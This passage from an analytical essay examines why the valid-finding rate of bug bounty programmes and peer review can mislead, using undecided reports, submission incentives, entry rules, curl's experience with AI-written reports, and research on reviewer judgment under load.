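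The rate of valid findings also goes up if submitters withdraw weak reports before anyone judges them and the programme leaves those reports out of the total. Conferences face a similar choice about whether to count withdrawn papers in their acceptance rates.

### Submissions without a verdict

Many submissions never get a verdict, or haven't got one yet. A programme can include them in the total, which treats them as invalid, or leave them out and report the decided rate, which is the valid share of submissions with a verdict.

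Liu and colleagues provide the best data on this. They collected 120,918 bug reports that people opened in 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. They chose 100 of the projects at random from popular GitHub projects with 500 to 4,000 issues each, and added the Linux kernel. A language model labelled each report by how the reporter had used AI and whether maintainers had judged the bug valid, invalid or neither. A second model also labelled every report, and three human reviewers checked the original discussions wherever the two models disagreed. This catches many errors, but not those that both models made.

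They identified 3,000 reports that involved AI. Such reports made up 0.7% of the total in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the comparison group includes reports from people who used AI without mentioning it or being suspected of it.

The valid share of AI-involved reports with a verdict rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter, after adjustment for project and type of AI use. Over the same period, the share of AI-involved reports without a verdict rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. Liu and colleagues therefore caution that the improvement applies only to reports with a verdict.

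How much the undecided reports could matter is easy to work out. Let u be the undecided share and d the decided rate. If every undecided report turns out to be invalid, the final rate is (1 − u)d. If every one turns out to be valid, it is u higher. So

(1 − u)d ≤ final rate ≤ (1 − u)d + u

With 52% of reports undecided and 60% of decided reports valid, the final valid rate can range from 29% (0.48 × 0.60) if none of the undecided reports are valid to 81% if all of them are. The gap between these limits always equals the undecided share, however many reports the study covers. If the undecided reports were half as likely to be valid as the decided ones, the final rate would be about 44%.

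With so many reports undecided, these limits can't prove that quality improved. Even if the rate among decided reports had risen from 10% in 2024 to 100% in 2026, the final rate could still be as high as 49% for 2024 and as low as 48% for 2026.

But the limits describe extreme cases, and a real improvement is still the most likely explanation. If the decided rate in 2024 was 50% and no undecided report in either period was valid, the decided rate would have had to rise to about 59% to keep the valid share of all reports constant. A trend of 4.89 percentage points a quarter would pass 59% within two quarters, and the study covers eleven quarters.

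Some of the growth in undecided reports may also be because maintainers had less time to judge newer reports. Liu and colleagues collected the verdicts available on 24 October 2026, more than two years after the reports from early 2024 but less than four weeks after those from the end of September. The decided rate still trended upward when the latest quarter was left out.

The study separates reports where AI found the bug from reports where AI helped someone describe or investigate a bug they had already run into.

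| | Valid | Invalid | Undecided | Decided rate | Limits on the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the bug | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% | 26–88% |
| AI assisted a person | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% | 32–79% |
| No known AI use | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% | 29–72% |

Overall, reports of AI-discovered bugs have the highest decided rate and the lowest valid share. When Liu and colleagues compared reports within the same project and quarter, the valid share was 10.9 percentage points lower for reports of AI-discovered bugs than for reports with no known AI use. The difference in the decided rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

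Some of the undecided reports are already closed. Maintainers closed 160 AI-discovered reports within 90 days, but 96 of these never got a clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments. A project that closes reports this way can clear its backlog without affecting its decided rate, and an overseer watching both figures would think review was going well.

The total number of bug reports in the sample stayed fairly stable as the share involving AI grew. In about 84% of the AI-involved reports, a person had encountered the bug and used AI to help with it. The study is therefore good evidence of how AI-involved reports fare when the workload is steady, but it can't show what happens to verdicts when AI multiplies submissions, as it has at curl and on HackerOne.

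### Why quick verdicts are not a random sample

Undecided submissions may not turn out like the decided ones, because the time reviewers need often depends on what they find. Assuming the two groups are alike would be reasonable if reviewers picked submissions at random and took equally long over each.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that most reports to curl describe no real security problem and that the team quickly dismisses them. If a report may have merit, the team asks the reporter questions, tests any code that came with it and discusses the result. Assessment can take from hours to several days. Early verdicts therefore include too many rejections, so the decided rate starts out too low.

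Growth in submissions makes this worse. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports in January and 2,000 in February, and a quarter are valid in both months. Reviewers reject invalid reports in the month they arrive and confirm valid ones a month later. In February they reject 1,500 new reports and confirm 250 from January, so only 14% of that month's decisions are confirmations. If another 2,000 reports arrive in March, the figure returns to 25%, although the quality of the reports never changed. A decided rate that holds steady during a surge may therefore mean that the quality of reports has improved.

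The decided rate can also be too high at first, if good reproducers let reviewers confirm real faults faster than they can rule out plausible but wrong claims. It started too high in the OSS Scanner batch. Stenberg published the reports over several days, and 34 were public when VulnCheck counted them on 9 November. The maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities and rejected 19, a decided rate of 24%, and had not yet assessed the other nine. By 18 November they had reached an initial verdict on all 45 reports, and the rate was 11%.

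The limits hold only if reviewers don't reverse their verdicts. On 9 November, six of the 45 reports were confirmed and 20 had no public verdict, so the final rate should have been between 13% (6 of 45) and 58% (26 of 45). The final rate was 11%, below the lower limit, because only five confirmations remained, which suggests that the maintainers reversed at least one.

Liu and colleagues also compared the valid and invalid reports among 68,773 that had a verdict. They reported the odds of a report being valid, meaning the number of valid reports for each invalid one. When reporters had used AI to reproduce or test a bug, the odds were 2.25 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance of being valid into 69%. The odds were 1.42 times as high when AI helped diagnose the problem. When AI helped write the report, they were 1.05 times as high, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The results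 don't show that reproducing a bug with AI makes a report valid, since careful reporters may be more likely to do it. Because the analysis leaves out undecided reports, it also can't show whether reproduction helps a report get a verdict.

It probably does. Liu and colleagues themselves submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs, after rerunning each reproducer on the latest version of the software and having colleagues check the claim. Maintainers accepted 37 and rejected two, leaving 14 undecided. About 74% of these reports got a verdict, compared with 38% of the AI-discovered reports in the main sample. Maintainers accepted 95% of the reports they decided, and the final rate will be about 70% even if none of the remaining 14 proves valid.

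A reproducer is not enough unless someone has checked it. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the reproducers that reporters had explicitly described as AI-generated, against 5.1% of the others. The first figure is based on only 34 reproducers, eight of which failed, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Maintainers can also reject a reproducer and still accept the bug. Even in reports they judged valid, they rejected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes, so a report can be counted as valid when its explanation is wrong.

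Sometimes reviewers choose what to judge first. The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings give priority to those of high or critical severity. By early October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, or roughly a fifth. By 2 November, they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966, or 17%. If none of the unreviewed candidates were valid, the final rate would be 16%, and if all of them were, it would be 99%. The true rate is unlikely to be near 16%, since 94.2% of the reviewed findings were valid. But those were mostly the findings that looked most serious, so we can't assume the same rate for the rest.

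HackerOne's early count for March 2026 needs the same caution. If a fifth of the 46,947 reports still had no verdict and the 25% was the valid share of those with verdicts, the final rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, or about 9,400 to 18,800 valid reports. Taking 25% of all the reports gives about 11,700. If the 25% was instead a share of all reports received, it could only rise as more verdicts came in, unless reviewers reversed some of their confirmations.

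## Who submits and what is filtered out first

A reviewer sees a report only if someone decides it is worth sending and it meets the programme's rules. Both filters can raise or lower the valid-finding rate, even if reviewers stay accurate and the definition of "valid" doesn't change.

### When a report is worth sending

Suppose a valid report earns a reward R, and preparing and sending a report costs c in time and money. Someone who thinks reviewers will accept their report with probability q expects to earn qR. Submitting pays when qR is greater than c, or

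q > c / R

Curl used to pay about $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. If a report takes $100 worth of someone's time, it is worth sending only when its chance of earning the $500 reward is above 20%. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the threshold falls to 1%.

When reports take less work to submit, people send in ones they used to keep to themselves because they were probably wrong. A hypothetical pool might contain 10,000 possible reports, each earning $500 if valid.

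| Possible reports | Chance of being valid | Worth sending at $100? | Worth sending at $5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | yes | yes |
| 2,000 | 10% | no | yes |
| 7,000 | 2% | no | yes |

At a cost of $100, the programme receives 1,000 reports, of which about 400 are valid. At $5, it receives all 10,000, of which about 740 are valid. The number of valid findings nearly doubles even though the rate falls from 40% to 7.4%, so a falling rate doesn't rule out more discovery.

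A steady rate of valid findings also needs an explanation. Easier submission alone should have lowered the rate, so something else must have offset that effect. Better tools are the obvious candidate, since the AI that writes a report may also find more real flaws or discard mistaken findings before anyone submits them. But stricter entry rules or more lenient reviewers could hold the rate steady too.

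Producing a finding can cost far less than $5. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Spending half an hour checking each one would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check. At 9 cents per finding, a $500 reward would justify submitting one with a 1 in 5,600 chance of being valid, if writing it up were free.

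Submitters have no reason to count the $36 review cost, because the programme pays it. Suppose a valid finding is worth exactly its $500 reward. A report is then worth the combined cost of the submitter's $5 and the reviewer's $36 only if its chance of being valid is above about 8%. Submitters can expect to gain from any report with a chance above 1%, so they have reason to send reports whose combined cost exceeds their expected value.

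### Two groups behind one rate

Even if better tools offset the effect of easier submission, the two changes may affect different people. In the next example, established submitters get much better at finding flaws, while newcomers multiply and stay as unreliable as before.

| | Reports, earlier | Valid, earlier | Reports, later | Valid, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established submitters | 8,000 | 2,400 (30%) | 8,800 | 3,960 (45%) |
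| Newcomers | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 8,800 | 440 (5%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) | 17,600 | 4,400 (25%) |

The programme now gets 1,900 more valid findings, as the overseer says. Established submitters supplied 1,560 of them, though they sent only 800 of the 7,600 added reports. Newcomers sent the other 6,800, and 95% of those were invalid.

This matters when the overseer has to choose a policy. Going by the average, barring newcomers would halve the workload and lose half the valid findings, which sounds like a bad trade. In fact it would lose 440 of the 4,400, or 10%. (Some of today's newcomers would also have become tomorrow's established submitters, so the long-run loss is probably larger.)

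The overall rate can also fall when both groups improve. If the established group's rate had risen to 35% and the newcomers' to 8%, the overall rate would have fallen to 21.5%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a trend found in every one of them. Reporting separate rates for new and returning submitters would reveal both problems.

Bounty programmes can depend on very few people. Curl's first 69 bounty payments went to 27 people, and Harry Sintonen received 25 of the payments. More recently, Stenberg reports, the firm Aisle has found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or individual. A single Aisle audit accounted for 18 of the vulnerabilities announced with curl's October 2026 release. One firm's decision to examine curl can therefore change the project's figures considerably, regardless of what others submit.

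Skilled submitters don't always have a high valid rate, though. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models, and produced a list of 22 issues. The maintainers were treating one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) described the result in *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026*. An auditor who hands over a list has little reason to leave out doubtful items, because adding another takes almost no effort. The same may be true of the OSS Scanner batch, which had a valid rate of 11%.

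### Curl before and after its bounty

Curl has the best public record of how the rate of valid findings changed as AI-written reports arrived. Its bug bounty began in April 2019, and over about five and a half years the project confirmed 73 of 477 reports (15%) as vulnerabilities. By the middle of 2025, the confirmed share had fallen to around 5%, according to Ding and colleagues. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

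| | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 6 or 7 a month | about 15% |
| 2025 | 3 or 4 a week by September | around 5% |
| April 2026 | one every 20 hours | 15–16% |

The April volume comes from Stenberg (2026), *Daniel's week, April 18, 2026*, and the April rate comes from *High-Quality Chaos*. The middle row shows that the rate collapsed before it recovered. An overseer who compared only the top and bottom rows would conclude that the rate had held steady while reports multiplied.

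At least three things changed between the collapse and the recovery. Curl stopped paying. It also left HackerOne for GitHub, the code-hosting site, and returned to HackerOne in March after finding GitHub "not good enough" for handling reports. AI models also improved.

Ending the bounty could explain a drop in invalid reports, but it can't explain the increase in valid ones. In 2025, curl received 3.5 reports a week, of which 5% were valid, or about one real vulnerability every six weeks. If only invalid reports had stopped, the valid share could have returned to 15–16%, but volume would have dropped to about one report a week. Instead, volume rose to more than eight reports a week, and about 1.3 of them described real vulnerabilities, roughly seven times the 2025 rate.

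Read literally, the threshold formula predicts that nobody will submit when R is zero. But people also submit for other rewards, such as public credit for a vulnerability or publicity for an AI tool, so ending a bounty drives away only those who want just the cash. That would raise the rate of valid findings if the cash-seekers were the ones gambling on weak reports. In his 2024 account, Stenberg blames the money for attracting "luck-seekers" who tried to earn a few dollars the easy way.

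The return to HackerOne doesn't explain much by itself, because curl was already using HackerOne in 2025 when the rate collapsed. HackerOne lowers a submitter's reputation score when a programme closes a report as not applicable, which Stenberg had called only a "mild deterrence". The penalty may deter more people when there is no cash reward to offset it, a combination curl had not tried before March.

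Improved AI models are the explanation that best fits the evidence. They can explain why the volume and quality of reports rose together, and why maintainers of other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Those projects are the closest thing to a control group, since they had not all ended a bounty and changed platforms that winter. But the people who answered his poll were friends who happened to see it, so they may not be representative.

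The data can't show how much each change contributed, because curl made its changes within weeks of one another and had no comparison group of submitters who were still being paid. It would help to know whether the people who sent reports in 2025 were still submitting in 2026, and with better results. Better tools would be the likely reason if those people had improved, but the end of the reward would look more important if they had left.

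The recovered rate also doesn't show that a larger share of curl's reports now describe real faults. Up to 2024, about 35% did, including the 19% that described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, and the other 65% described no bug at all. In 2026, about 59% have described a real fault, and the remaining 41% or so includes any duplicates.

Even so, 41% of the April volume is about 3.5 reports a week, which was curl's rate for all reports in September 2025. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that invented and hallucinated reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Curl evidently still receives reports that are wrong in more ordinary ways.

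### Curl's figures since April

Curl's later figures are mostly counts. In late May the maintainers projected 55 published vulnerabilities for 2026. By September they had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, September 18, 2026*). By mid-November they had confirmed 81 since January, nearly eight a month, compared with about one a month during the bounty's first five and a half years.

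The number of reports curl receives has been very uneven. From 1 July to 3 August, curl stopped taking vulnerability reports to give its maintainers a rest. Stenberg expected that people might have been saving up reports, with many duplicates among them (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026). But three weeks after reopening, few reports were arriving, and the maintainers had confirmed nothing new that week (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, August 23, 2026*). Some of July's reports may never have reached curl. In October, about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row (Stenberg, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*).

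That surge led curl to change its procedure again. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems publicly on GitHub, and keeps only the serious ones private on HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if someone sends a lesser vulnerability to HackerOne anyway, the maintainers ask them to resubmit it and close the original as "informative". Over 90% of curl's reports in recent years have been below high severity. The valid share of curl's reports on HackerOne could therefore fall almost to zero without any change in what people find, and a platform-wide average would include that drop.

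### Entry rules that act before the count

Most programmes can't pause submissions for a month, so they make submitting harder. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the rules that platforms and programmes have adopted.

| Where | Rule |
|---|---|
| Immunefi | New researchers can send one report every 24 hours until one earns a payment |
| Cantina | Submitters stake a deposit and lose it for spam or low-effort AI reports |
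| Code4rena | Submitters with a poor record can send fewer reports |
| Sherlock | Submitters get no payout until they have enough valid reports and a high enough valid share |
| Bugcrowd | Permanent bans for sending low-effort reports in bulk |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | New researchers without a track record can't submit |

Sherlock's rule dates from July 2023, before the surge in submissions. Bugcrowd announced its bans in March 2026, after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks.

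Penalties change the threshold for submitting. If a rejected report costs its sender L, in money or reputation, submitting pays when qR − (1 − q)L is greater than c, which rearranges to

q > (c + L) / (R + L)

If the reward is $500 and a report costs $5 to prepare, a penalty of about $120 brings the threshold back to 20%, where it was when preparation cost $100. Cantina refunds the deposit if a rejected report was made in good faith, which lowers an honest submitter's expected loss. Reputation penalties work only on people with a reputation to lose, so L is close to zero for someone with a new account. This is presumably why Immunefi and Node.js single out newcomers.

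A cap of one report a day gives submitters a reason not to send a report with a 1% chance of being valid, because it would use up their only slot. They have to pick their best report, so the valid share should rise even if their tools are no better.

GitHub also runs a bounty for flaws in its own service, and now requires a working proof of concept, a demonstration that an attacker could do harm. Meeting this requirement takes much less effort than it used to. Stenberg writes that building a proof of concept was once a complicated part of a reporter's work and is now "just a prompt or two". The rule may still help, since someone who has to demonstrate an attack can discover that it doesn't work.

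GitHub also now gives branded merchandise, where it might once have paid cash, for findings that lead to a fix but carry no significant security risk. If a T-shirt is worth $25 to someone, a report that costs $5 to prepare needs a 20% chance of success to be worth sending. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

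All these rules can keep the valid-finding rate steady by removing reports before anyone counts them. Suppose a programme received 10,000 reports last year, and 25% were valid. This year people want to send 20,000, of which 15%, or 3,000, are valid. A new rule deters 8,900 of the invalid reports and 300 of the valid ones. The programme therefore receives 10,800 reports, of which 2,700, or 25%, are valid. The overseer sees 8% growth at constant quality, but the number of reports people want to send has doubled, a smaller share of them are valid, and 300 real flaws have gone unreported.

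Those 300 are a plausible addition. Oyama and colleagues cite the security firm GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys. Triagers closed the reports as informative because they wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys, which would have required an actual attack.

### Programmes that stop counting

Google tried stricter rules for its open-source bug bounty before closing part of the intake. In March it warned about AI-generated reports of attacks that couldn't happen, and about real bugs that barely affected security. It then demanded more proof for some tiers of its projects and stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in others, as HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026) reports. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities altogether until early 2027.

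Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the freeze to invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reports that Google called many of the automated submissions invalid, while HWSW says the overwhelming majority were. Nextcloud has also suspended its programme, and HackerOne has suspended the Internet Bug Bounty, which used to fund curl's rewards.

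Google's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI submissions are generally as good as earlier ones. It also points to a bias in the evidence. Programmes whose valid rate collapses are the most likely to close or change their rules, and closed programmes no longer report a rate, so those still publishing figures are a favourable sample.

Closing a programme can also raise a platform's share of valid reports. Suppose a platform receives 40,000 reports, of which 25% are valid, and 4,000 of them come from a programme where only 5% are valid. If that programme closes, the platform's rate rises to 27%, even though the remaining reports are no better and there are 200 fewer valid ones. A platform can check for this effect by calculating the rate only for programmes that were open throughout the period.

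### Whether harder entry helps the vendor

Barring some people from submitting saves review time but may leave more flaws for attackers to find. Oyama and colleagues study this trade-off by extending a 2024 mathematical model of bug bounties by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang.

In the model, a vendor sets its bounty, and researchers join the programme as long as their expected gain covers the cost of taking part. Researchers and attackers then race to find the same severe flaws. A stricter entry rule raises the cost of taking part, so some researchers leave. Attackers never submit reports, so the rule does not apply to them.

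The vendor's total cost has three components:

cost = damage from flaws that attackers find first + bounties paid + β × researchers' total search effort

The last term is the cost of triage. The model has no count of reports, so this term rests on the assumption that reports increase in proportion to search effort. The triage burden, β, combines the number of reports per unit of effort with the cost of processing each one.

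In the main example, a stricter rule shrinks the pool from about 26 researchers to 9. Each remaining researcher searches harder because there are fewer rivals, but total effort still falls by about 60%. Attackers find roughly 40% more of the severe flaws before researchers do. Whether the vendor gains depends on β.

| Triage burden β | Change in the vendor's cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 |
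| 0.4 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | −3.28 |

In the model's own units, the vendor's cost before the change is 13.1 when β is zero. The vendor gains from the change only if β is above about 0.21, the point at which savings on triage and bounties equal the added damage from attackers.

The more a vendor stands to lose from an exploited flaw, the heavier its triage burden must be before the rule lowers its overall cost. When β is zero, the rule raises the vendor's cost by 0.51 if an exploited flaw does 10 units of damage, and by 11.01 if it does 100.

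The vendor in this example leaves its bounty unchanged. If it can adjust the bounty after the rule comes in, the rule never helps it in the main example, because a vendor that wants fewer researchers can pay less. The authors doubt that real vendors adjust so smoothly. Curl's experience is another reason for doubt, since cutting its bounty to zero did not reduce the number of reports for long.

In the model, each remaining researcher's chance of being first to a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Average earnings and success rates on the platform's dashboard also go up, so the platform might not notice that researchers as a group are finding fewer flaws.

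Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that avoids most of the modelling. An entry rule has certainly helped the vendor if

savings > damage per exploited flaw × drop in valid severe reports

This test assumes the worst case, that attackers find every flaw researchers no longer report. Suppose a rule saves $300,000 a year and the vendor gets two fewer valid severe reports. If each exploited flaw costs $100,000, the rule still saves money, because the two flaws would cost at most $200,000. If each costs $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not find either flaw.

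The model leaves out the low-quality reports that entry rules are meant to stop, and it assumes that every report costs the same to process. Deterring junk therefore brings no benefit in the model, which makes entry rules look worse than they probably are. The main example also assumes that attackers usually find flaws first. In the paper's recalibration, where attackers find between 5% and 50% of severe flaws first, the break-even point falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so a rule would help more vendors.

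Attackers and researchers may not be looking for the same flaws. The paper cites data from RAND, a research institute, in which the chance that two parties had found the same flaw was under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after fourteen years. If the overlap is small, losing researchers helps attackers less. A real vendor therefore can't use the break-even value to decide what to do, but the trade-off held under all fourteen sets of assumptions the paper tested.

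When a new rule takes effect, an overseer should check the number of valid severe reports as well as the rate. If the rate rises and the number doesn't fall, the rule is probably keeping out junk, but if the number does fall, the rule may be keeping out researchers too.

### When the easy bugs run out

The valid rate also depends on how many flaws are left to find. Once a project fixes a reported flaw, nobody can find it again. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that current tools can detect, and each year submitters find half of the remaining flaws and send 200 invalid reports. They find 50 flaws in the first year, 25 in the second and about 12 in the third. The valid rate falls from 20% to 11% and then to 6%, although the submitters are as skilled and careful as before.

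To hold the rate at 20%, another 50 detectable flaws have to appear each year. Some come from new code, and others are older flaws that a better tool can now detect. A steady rate during rapid AI progress may therefore depend on that progress continuing, so we can't assume the rate would hold if the tools stopped improving.

Curl shows few signs of running out of vulnerabilities. The project has confirmed dozens since Anthropic's Mythos model first scanned its code. Stenberg recalls in *The pressure* (2026) that this scan found only one low-severity problem, which people took as a sign of how thoroughly others had already checked the code. Announcing a batch of vulnerabilities also leads to new findings, because researchers immediately have their models look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code or for gaps in the fixes.

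Some evidence suggests that the findings are getting less serious, and Stenberg said so in his October slides. But he had already noticed a shift towards minor flaws in 2024, before the AI surge, and attributed it mainly to more people looking harder. And in September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was among the worst flaws in curl for a long time, and the first the project had rated high severity since October 2023.

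*High-Quality Chaos* mentions a suggestion that findings will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, a technique that tests programs with huge numbers of random inputs. Findings of serious flaws may level off well before findings of trivial ones. Stenberg calls the number of ways to combine curl's options and protocols "almost infinite", so submitters could keep finding small discrepancies long after dangerous flaws became scarce. If the maintainers accepted these discrepancies as vulnerabilities, the valid-finding rate could stay at 15% while the findings improved users' safety less and less.

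## Human and automated reviewers under load

HackerOne's submissions grew by 76% in a year, and few programmes can add reviewers that fast. Reviewers then have less time for each submission. They may become worse at telling valid submissions from invalid ones, or they may still tell them apart as well as before but become more lenient or stricter.

### Separation and the bar

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, distinguishes these changes. Suppose every submission gives the reviewer an impression of how valid it looks, scored as a number. Invalid submissions score 0 on average and valid ones score d. Within each group, scores scatter around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer accepts anything that scores above a bar, k. Then

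sensitivity = Φ(d − k)

1 − specificity = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The separation, d, measures how well the reviewer can tell the groups apart. Raising the bar lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, but doesn't change d.

In the two-year example, reviewers began with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, which correspond to a separation of 3.16 and a bar of 1.88. The table starts with these values and keeps the base rate at 25%.

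| Change | Sensitivity | Specificity | Valid-finding rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 97% | 25% | 91% |
| Bar rises by 0.5 | 78% | 99% | 20% | 97% |
| Bar falls by 0.5 | 96% | 92% | 30% | 79% |
| Valid submissions look worse by 1 | 61% | 97% | 18% | 87% |
| Invalid submissions look better by 1 | 90% | 81% | 37% | 61% |
| Valid look worse by 0.5, invalid better by 0.5 | 78% | 92% | 26% | 76% |

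When reviewers get worse at separating valid submissions from invalid ones, the rate can move either way. It falls if they skim and overlook the merits of valid submissions, and it rises if AI makes invalid submissions more convincing. Both happen in the last row, where the rate moves by only a point while the share of accepted findings that are false rises from 9% to 24%.

Whether a heavier load raises or lowers reviewers' bar for acceptance probably depends on what they do with submissions they don't have time to finish reviewing. The triagers Ellis described gave plausible reports the benefit of the doubt, so running out of time would lower their bar. A journal referee who can't follow an argument may well recommend rejection, which raises the bar.

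Reviewers don't always become less accurate the longer they work. In 2024, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts who had read more than a million women's mammograms for signs of cancer. As the experts worked through a batch, they got faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in sensitivity. Laboratory studies of long monitoring tasks, by contrast, usually find that people detect less as a session goes on. The share of women called back fell, so someone tracking only that share might have blamed tiredness when accuracy had improved. These results come from reading single batches of mammograms, though, and may not hold for months of overload.

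### Rare findings are easier to miss

Many more invalid submissions also make valid ones a smaller share of the total, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner simulated baggage screening in a laboratory by asking people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

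When the base rate falls, this effect makes findings fall by a larger factor. Leaving false alarms aside, a searcher would report a tool in 8.4% of pictures at a base rate of 10%, and in 0.7% at a base rate of 1%. A tenfold drop in the base rate cuts findings twelvefold, so the effect of rarity on searchers can't explain a steady rate of valid findings.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged the result in 2007. They found that many of the misses were slips, in which people answered too fast and knew it, and that people caught these slips when they could correct their last answer. The same year, Wolfe's group published a longer series of experiments in which the effect proved robust. They traced it to people setting a higher bar for reporting a target, while still separating targets from non-targets as well as before. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback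 helped people keep the bar at the right level.

Radiologists seem to have the same problem at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They presumably knew by then that they were in a study, which may account for some of the difference.

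By these standards, valid reports were rare at curl in mid-2025, when they made up 5% of submissions, but they would not be rare at 25%. Critical flaws are rare almost everywhere. However, triagers may be less prone to this error than someone searching a whole image, because a bug report identifies where to look.

### Borderline findings look better among junk

David Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2018. They showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer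 shades blue.

A later experiment in the series was closer to peer review. Participants decided whether research proposals were ethical enough to go ahead. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants started to reject ambiguous ones they would previously have allowed.

A triager who has read forty worthless reports in a row may judge the next borderline one more favorably, which could hold the valid-finding rate steady while the base rate falls. In the two-year example, the base rate fell from 25% to 15%. If reviewers' separation had stayed at 3.16, lowering the bar from 1.88 to 1.18 would have kept the valid-finding rate at about 25% even without fatigue. Of 17,600 submissions, reviewers would have accepted about 2,580 valid ones and 1,780 invalid ones. The number of valid findings accepted would have grown by about 15% that year, while the overseer's figures implied growth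 of 76%.

The rate holds steady only if the bar falls by the right amount, though. If the bar had dropped only half as far, the rate would have fallen to about 20%, and if the bar had not moved, the rate would have been 16%. Levari's experiments give no reason to expect the lower bar to offset the decline exactly, so a partly masked decline is more likely than a completely hidden one.

Rarity makes people stricter in Wolfe's experiments but more lenient in Levari's. In 2021, Wanyi Lyu and colleagues, including both Levari and Wolfe, found that the direction depends on feedback. As targets grew rarer, people who were told after each answer whether they were right became stricter, while those who were never told became more lenient. The same happened with shapes that ranged from rounded to spiky.

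Triagers who run a reproducer get feedback within minutes, while referees may never learn whether a paper's result was true. Widening is therefore more likely in peer review, and in bug bounties it is more likely for questions that no test can settle, such as whether a small fault counts as a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers became stricter about minor vulnerabilities while confirming many more of them, which resembles the narrowing that Levari saw when blue dots became common. But they changed their standard knowingly, and nobody has tested whether professional triagers or referees shift theirs without noticing. In 2022, Levari attributed his effect to people judging each item by its rank among those they have seen. A written standard with worked examples should weaken that habit.

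### Overload at curl and at conferences

In May 2026, when curl was getting more than one security report a day, curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg wrote that the reports were long, detailed and better than ever. He was working more than he ever had, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He called the pressure "primarily mental", because the team could in theory ignore the reports but felt responsible for them.

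This is good evidence that reviewers were strained, but not that their verdicts got worse. It also shows that better reports can increase the load, because credible ones take much longer to assess. The July pause and the later move of minor reports to GitHub also changed curl's figures, whether or not anyone's judgment had worsened.

Complaints about overworked referees are just as common at computer science conferences, where submissions have also grown fast. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, checked whether their reviews had become worse. They sampled about 1,000 reviews from each year's round of reviewing at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and at ARR, a shared reviewing service for language research. They scored each review on how much it covered, how far authors could act on it, and how closely it referred to the paper.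 (The lowest score went to a review from 2019 that read, in full, "I will add it tomorrow".)

The median score didn't decline consistently across years or venues, and neither did the scores of the worst tenth of reviews. Human ratings of a smaller sample correlated with the automatic scores at between 0.5 and 0.8, so the scores capture something that readers value. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that complaints may have multiplied only because there are more reviews. If 10% of reviews are poor, a conference with four times as many reviews will have four times as many authors with a reason to complain.

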